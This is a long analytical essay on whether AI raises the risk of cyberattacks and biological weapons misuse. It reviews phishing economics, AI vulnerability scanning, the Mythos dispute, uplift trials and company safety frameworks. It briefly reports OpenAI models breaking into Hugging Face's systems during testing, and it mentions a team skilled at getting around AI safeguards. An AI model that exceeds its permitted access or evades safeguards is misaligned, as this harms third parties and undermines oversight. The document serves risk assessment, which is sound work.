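| Email | Click rate | Work per email | Expected income | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scam | 12% | 15 minutes | $0.38 | $1.38 | Loses about $1 |
| Human experts | 54% | 30 minutes | $1.73 | $2.75 | Loses about $1 |
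| AI alone | 54% | None | $1.73 | $0.05 | Earns about $1.68 |

Real scammers send the same text to thousands of people, so they don't spend the 15 minutes per email that the first row assumes. If they had to, nobody would send ordinary scam emails. If the only cost were the one cent for sending, the ordinary scam would earn about 37 cents per email.

The second row has the same problem. The experts in the trial wrote a single email that suited everyone in their group. If they spread 30 minutes of work over 25 people, they would earn about $1.61 per email, nearly as much as the AI. So AI adds very little when one email works for the whole group, and much more when the victims have little in common and an expert would have to write a new email for each. Heiding and colleagues expect the experts' emails to do worse with larger and more varied groups, but they did not test this.

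A bigger trial would help, but researchers can't freely deceive people. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) avoided this problem by asking participants to rate AI-written and real phishing emails. These ratings measure how suspicious an email looks rather than how many people fall for it.

### Victims once too small to bother with

Unpopular software has been fairly safe because the fixed cost of attacking it is too high for so few victims. V2V tracking is a poor way to follow one car for the same reason. Carlini and colleagues point out that a program with 10,000 users is easier to break into than one with ten million, but not a thousand times easier.

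To see whether AI might change this, they chose 200 browser extensions, which are small add-on programs, with fewer than 1,000 users each. They paid $270 for an AI model to read the code of all 200. The model reported flaws in 54. When the researchers checked these by hand, 19 were real, and three of those were severe. That is $90 per severe flaw, not including the cost of the manual checking.

Carlini and colleagues concluded that such attacks were probably not profitable yet. A thief who made ten cents from each of an extension's 500 users would earn $50 from a flaw that cost $90 to find. If the price of the AI fell by 90%, finding the flaw would cost $9 and the attack would be profitable. A drop of that size is plausible. By 2025, a small model did better than the original GPT-4 on one task the researchers tested, at less than a hundredth of GPT-4's launch price.

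Past crime figures would give no warning of such attacks, as with the example of people's dogs' names. Defenders may also be slow to react. When the researchers reported the flaws to the extensions' developers, one replied and fixed the problem, and the others never answered.

### The dispute over Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access only to selected organizations so that they could repair their software first. AISLE, which sells AI for finding and repairing flaws, replied that small, cheap models could do much of the same work. If so, restricting Mythos would achieve little, because attackers would already have an easier way to find the same flaws.

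*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by AISLE's chief scientist, Fort, describes the company's first test. Fort gave eight models the one function (a short section of a program) that contained a flaw Anthropic had showcased in the operating system FreeBSD. All eight spotted the flaw, including a model that costs 11 cents per million tokens (fragments of words). One model fully explained a second, subtler flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, and another came close.

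Spotting a flaw in a function that somebody has already picked out is a different task from finding it in a whole operating system, as a follow-up test shows. After a reader's challenge, Fort gave six models the flawed FreeBSD function and the repaired one, three times each. The models reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the flawed function, but also in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired one.

Suppose a program has 1,000 functions, only one of them has a flaw, and the models raise false alarms at that rate throughout. They will find the flaw but also raise about 666 false alarms. The true rate is probably lower, since a repaired function looks very much like the flawed one, but even 5% would mean 50 false alarms for one real flaw. Fort argued that a well-designed system can narrow the search for the models, not that they had found anything unaided.

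Semgrep, another company that sells tools for checking code, tried the harder task in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). Five models searched the entire file that contained each flaw, eight times per file. No run gave a fully correct account of either flaw, although one model twice identified the right FreeBSD function and part of the cause. When Semgrep showed the models only the function containing the flaw, the three leading commercial models recognized the FreeBSD flaw in every run but did much worse on the OpenBSD flaw.

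*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a professional security tester's review of the dispute, therefore goes slightly too far in saying that the models mostly failed even when they saw the right function. But it fairly criticizes AISLE's OpenBSD test because the instructions hinted at the kind of error to look for.

AISLE then built a simple program to do the narrowing. Fort's *System Over Model* describes how it gives every file to a cheap model, then makes the model check its own findings several times. In three runs with each of six models, the program detected the FreeBSD flaw in 13 of 18 runs. On the repaired version, it correctly found nothing in 17 of 18 runs, a large improvement over asking once.

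The developers knew about the FreeBSD flaw when they designed this test, so the new bugs they found are better evidence. A scan of about 35,000 FreeBSD files produced hundreds of reports. The team examined the 30 to 40 most promising and found several real bugs, including one that a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed and another that seems to be about 26 years old. All the computing, including the tests, cost less than $100, not counting the team's time examining the reports.

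So cheap models can find some flaws without human help if a good system directs them. It is less clear how far this extends. Fort does not report finding the OpenBSD flaw this way, and he acknowledges that the scanner would probably miss many flaws that AISLE has found by other means.

The dispute also leaves out the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks, which was Anthropic's main concern according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). AISLE asked its models to reason about attacks but did not have them build any. On one test of building attacks, Mythos gained full control through at least 16 of 41 browser flaws, while GPT-5.5 managed one or two, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*. AISLE's results are a good reason to doubt that anyone can keep flaw-finding to a select group, but they do little to justify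 releasing a model that also builds the attacks.

Even a justified restriction only delays attackers. Rescorla (2026) estimates in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that the best Chinese models, which anyone can download, have historically been six months to a year behind. If the same lag applies to building attacks, defenders had until some time between October 2026 and April 2027 to use their head start.

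### Estimating the added risk

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) is the most detailed attempt to quantify these effects. It uses the method that multiplies attackers, attempts, success rate and damage to estimate yearly losses without AI and with the best AI then available. It covers nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable governments.

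Estimated losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios. They rose most for amateur phishing, because AI could already help attackers research victims and write them personalized messages. Estimated losses fell for top-level espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The reasoning was that AI would mislead skilled attackers or get in their way, but the researchers think a flaw in the method also contributed. Some estimates with AI had narrower ranges than the skewed estimates without it, which lowered the average even where nobody expected AI to make attackers less effective.

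In some scenarios, the increases came mainly from AI bringing in more attackers, and in others from AI raising attackers' success rate or the damage they did. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause. AI did not consistently help beginners more than experts, so the findings only partly support the popular idea that it mostly helps amateurs.

The ransomware scenarios show a clearer pattern. With AI, more attackers went after small companies and succeeded much more often, while the figures for large companies hardly changed. This fits Carlini and colleagues' argument that AI makes small victims worth attacking.

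The numbers are shaky, and Murray and colleagues advise against using them for decisions. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight, the researchers had an AI model simulate five experts. In the one scenario with both kinds of estimate, the humans expected a far larger increase, sometimes more than ten times as large, so the other eight estimates may be too low. But the researchers also assumed that attackers could use AI without restrictions and that defenders would not respond with anything new, which may make the estimates too high.

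The best AI in the model is also now more than a year old. The method has trouble with beginners, the attackers who matter most to the skeptics' critics. If no beginner has ever attacked a certain kind of target, the losses they cause without AI are zero, and no percentage can describe an increase from zero.

### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same AI. The makers of the web browser Firefox fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, and the AI model Mythos found 271 of them, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*. Mythos found only one minor flaw in cURL, a widely used program for transferring data. Other AI tools had already searched cURL thoroughly, so there may have been little left to find, which is also a success for defenders.

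AI can also catch phishing. In Heiding and colleagues' tests, a model recognized 97% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms on 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen emails are too few to show that false alarms are rare enough for practical use. A filter that blocked one legitimate email in 20, which no company would accept, would still have about a 40% chance of letting all 18 through.

Rescorla nevertheless judges that AI currently favors attackers and may do so for some time. One reason is the delay between a patch's release and its installation. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) points out that a patch shows attackers where the flaw was, while many systems remain unpatched for a while. Mythos could turn newly published flaws into working exploits in hours instead of weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*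 (2026).

If half of the remaining vulnerable systems install the patch each week, an attacker who needs three weeks to build an exploit will find one system in eight still open, while one who needs three hours will find nearly all of them open.

In October 2026, many people expected this to happen to the web. The developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency patches on October 21 for two critical flaws. Researchers had found the flaws with the help of OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws had leaked early, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

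Five days later, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). A published flaw in most of the web did not immediately lead to a wave of break-ins, even though AI could build exploits in hours. An attacker who gets into a website still has to find a way to profit from it.

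But five days is a short time, and the precautions may be part of the explanation. Limiting access to a site makes it harder for attackers to reach and gives its owner a few days to install the fix.

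## Knowledge and skill: biological weapons information that is already public

Skeptics who doubt that AI makes biological terrorism more likely usually argue that anything a chatbot could tell a terrorist is already on the internet, and that terrorists have easier weapons. People often treat these as one argument, but a person can accept one and reject the other. The first compares a chatbot with a search engine, and the second compares diseases with guns and bombs.

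### What a text cannot supply

The claim that biological weapons information is already on the internet is largely true of documents. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports that study participants found relevant scientific papers online more easily than the researchers had expected. Some AI laws exempt information that is already public.

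A person who has the right text still has to recognize that it is the right one, understand it, and do the work by hand. Researchers use the term *tacit knowledge* for skill that people learn by practice and find hard to write down. For example, a baker can tell by touch when dough is ready but would struggle to explain how in a book.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a professor at George Mason University who recorded oral histories of Cold War biological weapons programs, is the best-known advocate of the view that this kind of skill matters. Her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* argues that a lack of expertise and organization holds such programs back more than a lack of information does.

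The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the standard example. It had money, laboratories and members with science degrees, and it attempted at least six biological attacks between 1990 and 1995. All of them failed, according to a reconstruction led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and summarized in *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks* (Sørensen, 2026). Fear of a police raid also repeatedly interrupted the cult's work. The cult used nerve gas in its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway.

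More documents would probably not have helped Aum much, but a chatbot might have, because it can answer questions. Someone whose experiment has failed can describe what happened, ask for likely causes and try again. This is part of the help a supervisor gives a student. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies in *Bio hazards* that people who need a model's help can't tell when its advice is bad. A good supervisor makes fewer mistakes than a model and can look at the experiment.

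Brent and McKelvey disagreed in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a 2025 paper for RAND, an American research organization. They argued that safety assessments had underestimated the danger, largely because the assessments assumed that the work takes skill that words can't convey. They pointed to people who had carried out complex technical tasks without formal training. These cases show that people can learn this way, but not how many of those who try will succeed.

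*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock, Mak and other scientists at the biosecurity organization SecureBio, objects that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. It estimates that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, while diagnosing a problem that nobody has documented takes years of experience. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related sciences in 2022, so basic laboratory skill is not rare. However, an attacker working in secret would not have the teachers that most of those graduates had.

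Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgment is a real barrier, but they say the simplest kinds of misuse don't require it. The disagreement is therefore about how much of the work is routine. Aum's failures suggest that the work takes more than basic training, but they happened thirty years ago and are evidence from only one cult.

### Plans on paper

Researchers use the term *uplift* for how much more a person can do when they add a tool, such as an AI model, to the resources they already have. The obvious baseline for a chatbot is the internet, so most studies give all participants internet access and a subset of them the AI as well.

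Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, ran an early comparison of this kind at RAND, using the models of summer 2023. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers in four invented scenarios. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two AI models. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan. Experts scored the plans from 1 to 9 for biological and for operational feasibility, and the researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean:

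viability = √(biological score × operational score).

This penalizes a lopsided plan. Scores of 9 and 1 give a viability of 3, while an ordinary average would give 5.

Teams with AI scored 3.30 on average and teams without it 3.52, and no plan was good enough to act on. The difference in scores could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.64). The published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI from roughly 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

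The people on a team made more difference than the AI. Two extra teams that had AI but little experience with either biology or AI models produced two of the three worst plans. An extra team of people skilled at getting around AI safeguards produced the best plan, but Mouton and colleagues attribute its biological score mainly to careful reading of scientific papers. Fewer experts judged that plan, and it did not go through the discussion round that lowered the other scores. One of the two models also refused many questions, so the results partly reflect its safeguards.

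OpenAI's study, published around the same time as RAND's, had 100 participants: 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Participants had up to five hours to complete five written research tasks. Biologists with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, and OpenAI acknowledged that a study of this size could detect only very large effects. The biologists' larger gain is also hard to interpret because they used a special version of the model that didn't refuse dangerous questions.

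By May 2025 the results had changed. Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The groups had only 8 to 10 people, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). AI for Less Suffering quotes Anthropic as saying that people with the new Claude 4 models "received much higher scores" and made substantially fewer critical errors.

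Anthropic then released Claude Opus 4, its strongest model at the time, with stricter safeguards intended for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make biological weapons. The company calls this level of danger ASL-3. It did not claim that Opus 4 had reached ASL-3. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* quotes the company's explanation that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible".

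That was a reasonable way to treat such a small trial, because in a group of eight, one person who scores 80 points higher than expected on a 100-point scale raises the average by 10 points. The result doesn't contradict RAND's either, since Anthropic tested models almost two years newer and had removed the refusals that slowed down RAND's teams.

### A trial in a laboratory

Unlike these studies, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) asked participants to do laboratory work. The trial was run by Active Site, a nonprofit in Massachusetts, and recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

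Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They practiced general skills like those scientists use to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff taught them safety and gave everyone a four-hour lesson on using AI, but otherwise left them to work alone. The main measure was how many completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

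Four people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%).

Nine successes are too few to show that AI was useless. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI cutting a novice's chances by three quarters or more than doubling them. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder than expected.

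Other measures leaned toward a small benefit from AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers designed an analysis of all the tasks together. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. This is weaker evidence than 22 independent comparisons would be, because people who dropped out at an early step are missing from all the later ones.

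Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that there was probably no large effect, which seems right for those models and users.

The trial gives some support to both sides of the dispute about tacit knowledge. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what a technique looks like. The researchers had expected growing cells to depend on the kind of skill people learn from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group learned to do it without a teacher.

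It is also hard to know how well the results would apply to a real attacker. The organizers made success easier by supplying a laboratory and materials and splitting the work into separate tasks. But the participants had at most 156 hours, and a determined person could spend years.

### Why good answers did not become good experiments

The benefit of AI is much clearer on written tests. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of difficult biology problems, giving them up to 13 hours for the longest. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also did better than experts using only the internet on three of the four sets for which the study had expert results.

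Even there, the models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them. The novices failed either to get the models' best answers or to recognize them. There are more ways to fail in a laboratory, where nobody states the problem in advance and a beginner may not notice a mistake until days later. A test score can therefore show that a model has knowledge without showing that a beginner can use it.

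Joe Torres, who led the laboratory trial, says in *Bio hazards* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), tried to work out how much these mistakes mattered. They and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' AI conversations and laboratory notebooks, focusing on a planning step in the DNA task that people could do entirely on a computer.

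Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as choosing correctly. Only 12 completed the task, a success rate of 21% for the laboratory part. The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested the right materials along with wrong ones and then used the wrong ones. 29 people had used a plan that could have worked, so the success rate may have been as high as 41%.

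If all 60 had planned correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, since the 29 who planned correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. But it suggests that bad advice held people back, as well as poor laboratory skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found and handle badly written questions better.

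This weakens the case for treating the 2025 result as permanent. A lack of hands-on skill would remain a barrier however good the advice became, but AI companies are already correcting wrong advice for other reasons. The prediction that newer models would help novices more still needs a trial with people, because relying on better answers alone has misled researchers before.

Such trials are slow, and the delay is a bigger obstacle than the cost. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reports that this one took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. One widely used set of written biology tests cost more, at $2.9 million. The sessions ended in August 2025, and the results appeared in February 2026, after companies had released newer models.

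### People who already have the skill

Trials of novices are weak evidence about trained scientists, who may be the people AI helps most. According to Sørensen, the 2026 biological threat assessment by Denmark's Centre for Biosecurity and Biopreparedness finds that AI gives only a limited advantage to people without a professional background but a significant one to competent people, above all in developing new weapons. The center expects that chatbots won't be much use to anyone without training and hands-on experience for some time, because chatbots make things up and it takes an expert to notice.

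This is a version of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point. If only experts can tell good advice from bad, they should gain more than novices from advice that is sometimes bad. Some evidence suggests that experts do gain. In a 2026 Anthropic trial with 33 biologists who had doctorates, those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1 on average and those with only the internet scored 0.37, although even the best plans were not fully workable. This trial also tested plans on paper, and nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial with experts.

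*Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) discusses five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September, in which scientists had used Claude for research that could be applied to weapons. All five involved trained people, as we would expect from the Danish assessment. But a novice who asks confused questions and gives up may never attract attention, so the five cases can't show who is trying.

The large number of novices gives AI companies a better reason to concentrate on them than ease of testing, which Sørensen thinks is the companies' main reason. The Danish center estimates that up to 30,000 people worldwide have a doctorate that qualifies them for advanced work with viruses. Suppose one adult in a million would like to cause mass death, whatever their education. The expected number among the 30,000 is 0.03, so there is probably nobody. Among five billion adults, it is 5,000. If AI gave the necessary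 skill to one in a thousand of those 5,000, there would be five capable attackers, more than 150 times the number expected among the specialists.

The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and the real share of novices whom AI could make capable may be zero. But the example shows why a small average benefit to novices isn't enough to judge the risk. The risk depends on whether a few exceptional people become capable, and a trial with 77 people in the AI group would almost certainly not include anyone that rare.

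### "Terrorists have easier weapons"

A skeptic could say that even if AI gave people real skill, terrorists would still choose guns and bombs, and for most terrorists this is almost certainly correct. Mouton and colleagues report that the Global Terrorism Database, a public record of attacks, lists 209,706 attacks over about fifty years. Of these, 36 used a biological weapon, or about one in 5,800. Those 36 attacks killed nine people in total, an average of 0.25 per attack.

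The usual reply is that a very unlikely attack can do more expected harm than a common one if it is much worse. Suppose terrorists bomb a public place every month and kill ten people each time, or 120 a year. Suppose also that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a biological attack that kills a million people. Expected deaths from the biological attack are 1,000 a year, more than eight times the deaths from the bombings, even though most centuries would pass without such an attack.

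The comparison with bombs also assumes that both weapons serve the same goal. A bomb is a real substitute for someone who wants publicity, revenge on a government or the release of prisoners. That person doesn't need an epidemic, which might kill their own supporters. But someone who wants to kill as many people as possible can't get the same result from a bomb, so the bomb doesn't dominate the disease in Breier and Hou's terms, however cheap the bomb is.

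The harm also extends beyond deaths. An earlier report from the Danish center (Center for Biosikring og Bioberedskab) warned that mere suspicion of biological weapons can cause enough fear to start a war.

Skeptics can answer that people who want mass death are extremely rare and have usually failed. Aum wanted mass death and had far more resources than a lone attacker, but it gave up on biological weapons in favor of chemical ones. Islamic State had hundreds of people working on chemical and biological weapons and a budget of more than $10 million a year, according to Sørensen. It carried out dozens of chemical attacks but never had a usable biological weapon. So even the groups least satisfied with ordinary weapons ended up using chemical weapons, which were easier.

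This is strong evidence that the probability has been low. It is weaker evidence about the worst case, because a record of small attacks contains little information about rare, very large ones. If each of the 36 biological attacks had had an 8% chance of becoming a catastrophe, there would still have been about a 5% chance of seeing none. Nobody thinks the true figure was near 8%, but that is because most of the attacks are known to have been small, not because of the count. The groups that failed also lacked the help that AI may now provide, so their record is only a baseline for estimating future risk.

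The severity argument, however, can make any threat look important if someone imagines enough deaths and multiplies them by a probability that nobody can check. If the chance in the example were one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the expected number of deaths would be one a year, and the monthly bombs would matter far more. It would help if anyone who says AI increases biological risk had both a sound account of how it would do so and a robust way to test that account, as Pellat, Bommasani and colleagues demand.

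### What forecasters expect

No such catastrophe has happened, so the only available probabilities are people's judgments. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people for theirs: 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The forecasters predicted the results of Active Site's trial before seeing them, and most expected far too much of AI. Their median prediction was that 27% of the people with AI would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. The virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40%.

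They also estimated the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%. Among the 65 who answered again after learning the trial's results, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. These figures include laboratory accidents, so the chance of a deliberate attack must be lower, and AI accounts for only part of that chance.

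The middle half of the first estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%. If such an outbreak killed exactly 100,000 people, the expected toll would be between 5 and 1,000 deaths a year. The low figure would make biological attacks a minor problem next to ordinary terrorism, while the high one would justify a great deal of spending. Experts who accept the severity argument can therefore still disagree about almost all of its implications.

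Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how a different result would change their estimates. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people with AI succeeded and only 5% of people without it, the median estimate for a large outbreak would rise to 0.7%. A fivefold increase in novices' success would roughly double the perceived risk. The forecasters seem to think that laboratory skill is an important obstacle but that others would remain, such as obtaining materials and avoiding the police. They didn't expect such a result soon. Their median prediction was that 7% of the people with AI would succeed in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% in 2030.

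Those predictions deserve caution. The forecasters overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory, but forecasters have also tended to underestimate how quickly it would improve on written tests, as Parry and colleagues point out. If wrong advice from AI caused much of the failure in 2025, progress on the tests could carry over to the laboratory faster than the forecasters assumed.

Governments can take precautions without an agreed probability. *AI and biotechnology* (2026), a report by the German parliament's technology assessment office (TAB), stresses how uncertain the future is but still recommends continuous monitoring because the consequences could be serious. It also discusses other precautions, including mandatory safety checks on orders for synthetic genes and better preparation for pandemics. The checks would apply whether a customer learned from a chatbot or at a university,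 and the preparation would also help against a natural pandemic.

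## The baseline: what counts as already available in company rules and law

A claim that a dangerous ability is "already available" needs to specify when, where and to whom. An exploit for a new software flaw may be available today even though it wasn't last month. A model may be available on a company's website, where the company can watch for misuse and close accounts, or as a file that anyone can run in private. A virologist can use a scientific paper that most teenagers couldn't understand. Companies and legislators have had to write these details down because they often decide which AI models need safeguards by comparing the models with what people already have.

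### Fixed and moving baselines

Suppose 20% of people who attempt some harmful task succeed with the tools that existed before AI. Companies then release ten models, one after another, and each makes success 5% more likely than the previous model did.

| Tools | Success rate | Increase over the previous model | Increase over the original tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tools | 20.0% | n/a | n/a |
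| Model 1 | 21.0% | 5% | 5% |
| Model 2 | 22.1% | 5% | 10.3% |
| Model 5 | 25.5% | 5% | 28% |
| Model 10 | 32.6% | 5% | 63% |

Each model raises the success rate by only 5% over the one before it, but together the ten models raise it by about 63%, because 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63. A company that restricts a model only if it adds more than 10% to what is already available will never restrict any of them, because its baseline moves up with each release. If it used a fixed baseline and compared every model with the original tools, it would restrict the second model and every later one.

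Small steps are also hard to detect. A trial would need about 25,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 21%, but only about 190 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 32.6%. The largest laboratory trial of AI and novices so far had 153 people in total. A company that tests each model against the last one will therefore usually find no statistically significant difference, even when a small difference exists.

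But a fixed baseline can make a company's decision look more important than it is. If anyone can already download the first nine models and the company withholds the tenth, the success rate stays at 31.0% instead of rising to 32.6%. Withholding the model prevents about 1.6 percentage points of a total rise of 12.6, and it also keeps the model from everyone who would have used it for good. If the tenth model were no more useful for harm than the ninth, withholding it would make no difference to the success rate.

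This argument is strong and correct about the tenth company, but the other nine companies could have said much the same about their own small steps. A moving baseline measures how much the next release will change the risk. A government deciding whether to regulate the industry mostly needs to know how much AI has changed the risk in total, which a fixed baseline measures.

### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out when the company must add safeguards before releasing a model. For biological and chemical weapons, the baseline is fixed at unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with that baseline.

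This wording specifies a type of person as well as a date. OpenAI defines a "novice" as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which excludes most of the public. "Unlimited access" makes the test harder to meet, since few real attackers can read every journal or use every tool.

The 2021 baseline is hard to test in 2026. Search engines now answer questions with AI, and AI has written many of the pages they find. A control group that uses today's internet gets help that nobody had in 2021, so a trial will probably understate how much AI has added since then.

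OpenAI's other comparisons are less fixed. The company closely tracks a type of risk only if the harm is "net new", meaning that existing tools could not produce it at that scale, for that attacker or at that cost. The definition gives 2021 only as an example of a baseline date. A harm that only governments could cause before would still be net new if a lone criminal could now cause it, so the definition avoids a common mistake in the easier-attacks argument. For hacking, the High level includes no comparison with earlier tools. A model reaches it by, for example, automating complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

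OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and European rules. It puts a model in the lowest biological tier if it offers minimal advantage over "publicly available information or search engines", without dating that comparison. The next tier compares the model with the tools available in 2021. The undated baseline could change as search engines improve, but a model that meets the 2021 test should still move up to the next tier.

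The *Preparedness Framework* also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must judge that lowering them does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

These conditions prevent the worst outcome, in which each company justifies weaker safeguards by pointing to the other. But if the least careful developer had no such rule and kept cutting its safeguards, OpenAI could weaken its own each time and still keep them slightly stronger. The condition about overall risk may not stop this, because the rival's release would already have raised the baseline against which OpenAI measures its own change.

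Rivals can also affect the decision in a less conspicuous way. When OpenAI's safety advisers judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, they consider, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments". The passage on that routine judgment doesn't require a public announcement.

OpenAI may soon have reason to use the clause. It says in its cybersecurity plan that advanced hacking ability is unlikely to stay with a few American companies for long. OpenAI sees this as a reason to give defenders better tools, which is a more cautious conclusion than that safeguards no longer matter.

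A rival's release also does not affect some risks. During testing in 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Another company's careless release would not have made that break-in any less harmful. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring the company has since expanded, which adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. A competitor that skips the monitoring saves that money, so companies still have an incentive to match the weakest rules in the industry.

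OpenAI is revising the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the framework dates from December 2023 and that OpenAI thinks it no longer fits the systems the company is building. In September 2026, OpenAI was still applying the existing definition of a Critical hacking threat to its Astra model.

### Different companies, different comparisons

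In its 2025 framework, Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. Taken literally, this test excludes a model that makes an attack ten times easier if a few experts could already carry it out. But Meta also counted an outcome as new if existing tools could not produce it at the same scale or cost. OpenAI based its own criteria partly on Meta's.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the rules of three other leading developers. Google DeepMind's threshold for hacking depends on whether a model adds expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. This baseline has no date, but it doesn't rise when a rival releases a model. Anthropic had no threshold for hacking. It had earlier said that the right level was unclear, and it dropped the category from its policy in February 2026. The same model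 could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold because of what it can do, but fall short of Google DeepMind's because the expected harm is too small.

The companies recognize that they depend on one another. Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind has written that its measures will protect society only if other developers provide similar protection.

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed a common minimum that outsiders could check, which any company could exceed. For hacking and biological weapons, they would estimate marginal risk much as Murray and colleagues did, by subtracting the expected harm without AI from the expected harm with it. The proposal then adjusts for where a model is available:

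harm under a given type of release = *s* × harm under public access,

where *s* is 1 if anyone can use the model through the company's servers. It is lower if the company restricts access, and can be higher if people can download the model and remove its protections. If public access would add $10 billion of harm a year and *s* is 0.1 for approved customers, giving access only to those customers would add $1 billion.

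The size of the baseline can determine whether a model crosses a harm threshold. The paper uses an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 totaled $16.6 billion. If a model increased cybercrime by 2%, the added harm would be $10 billion on the global estimate but $332 million on the FBI's figure. The model would exceed a threshold of $1 billion a year only on the global estimate.

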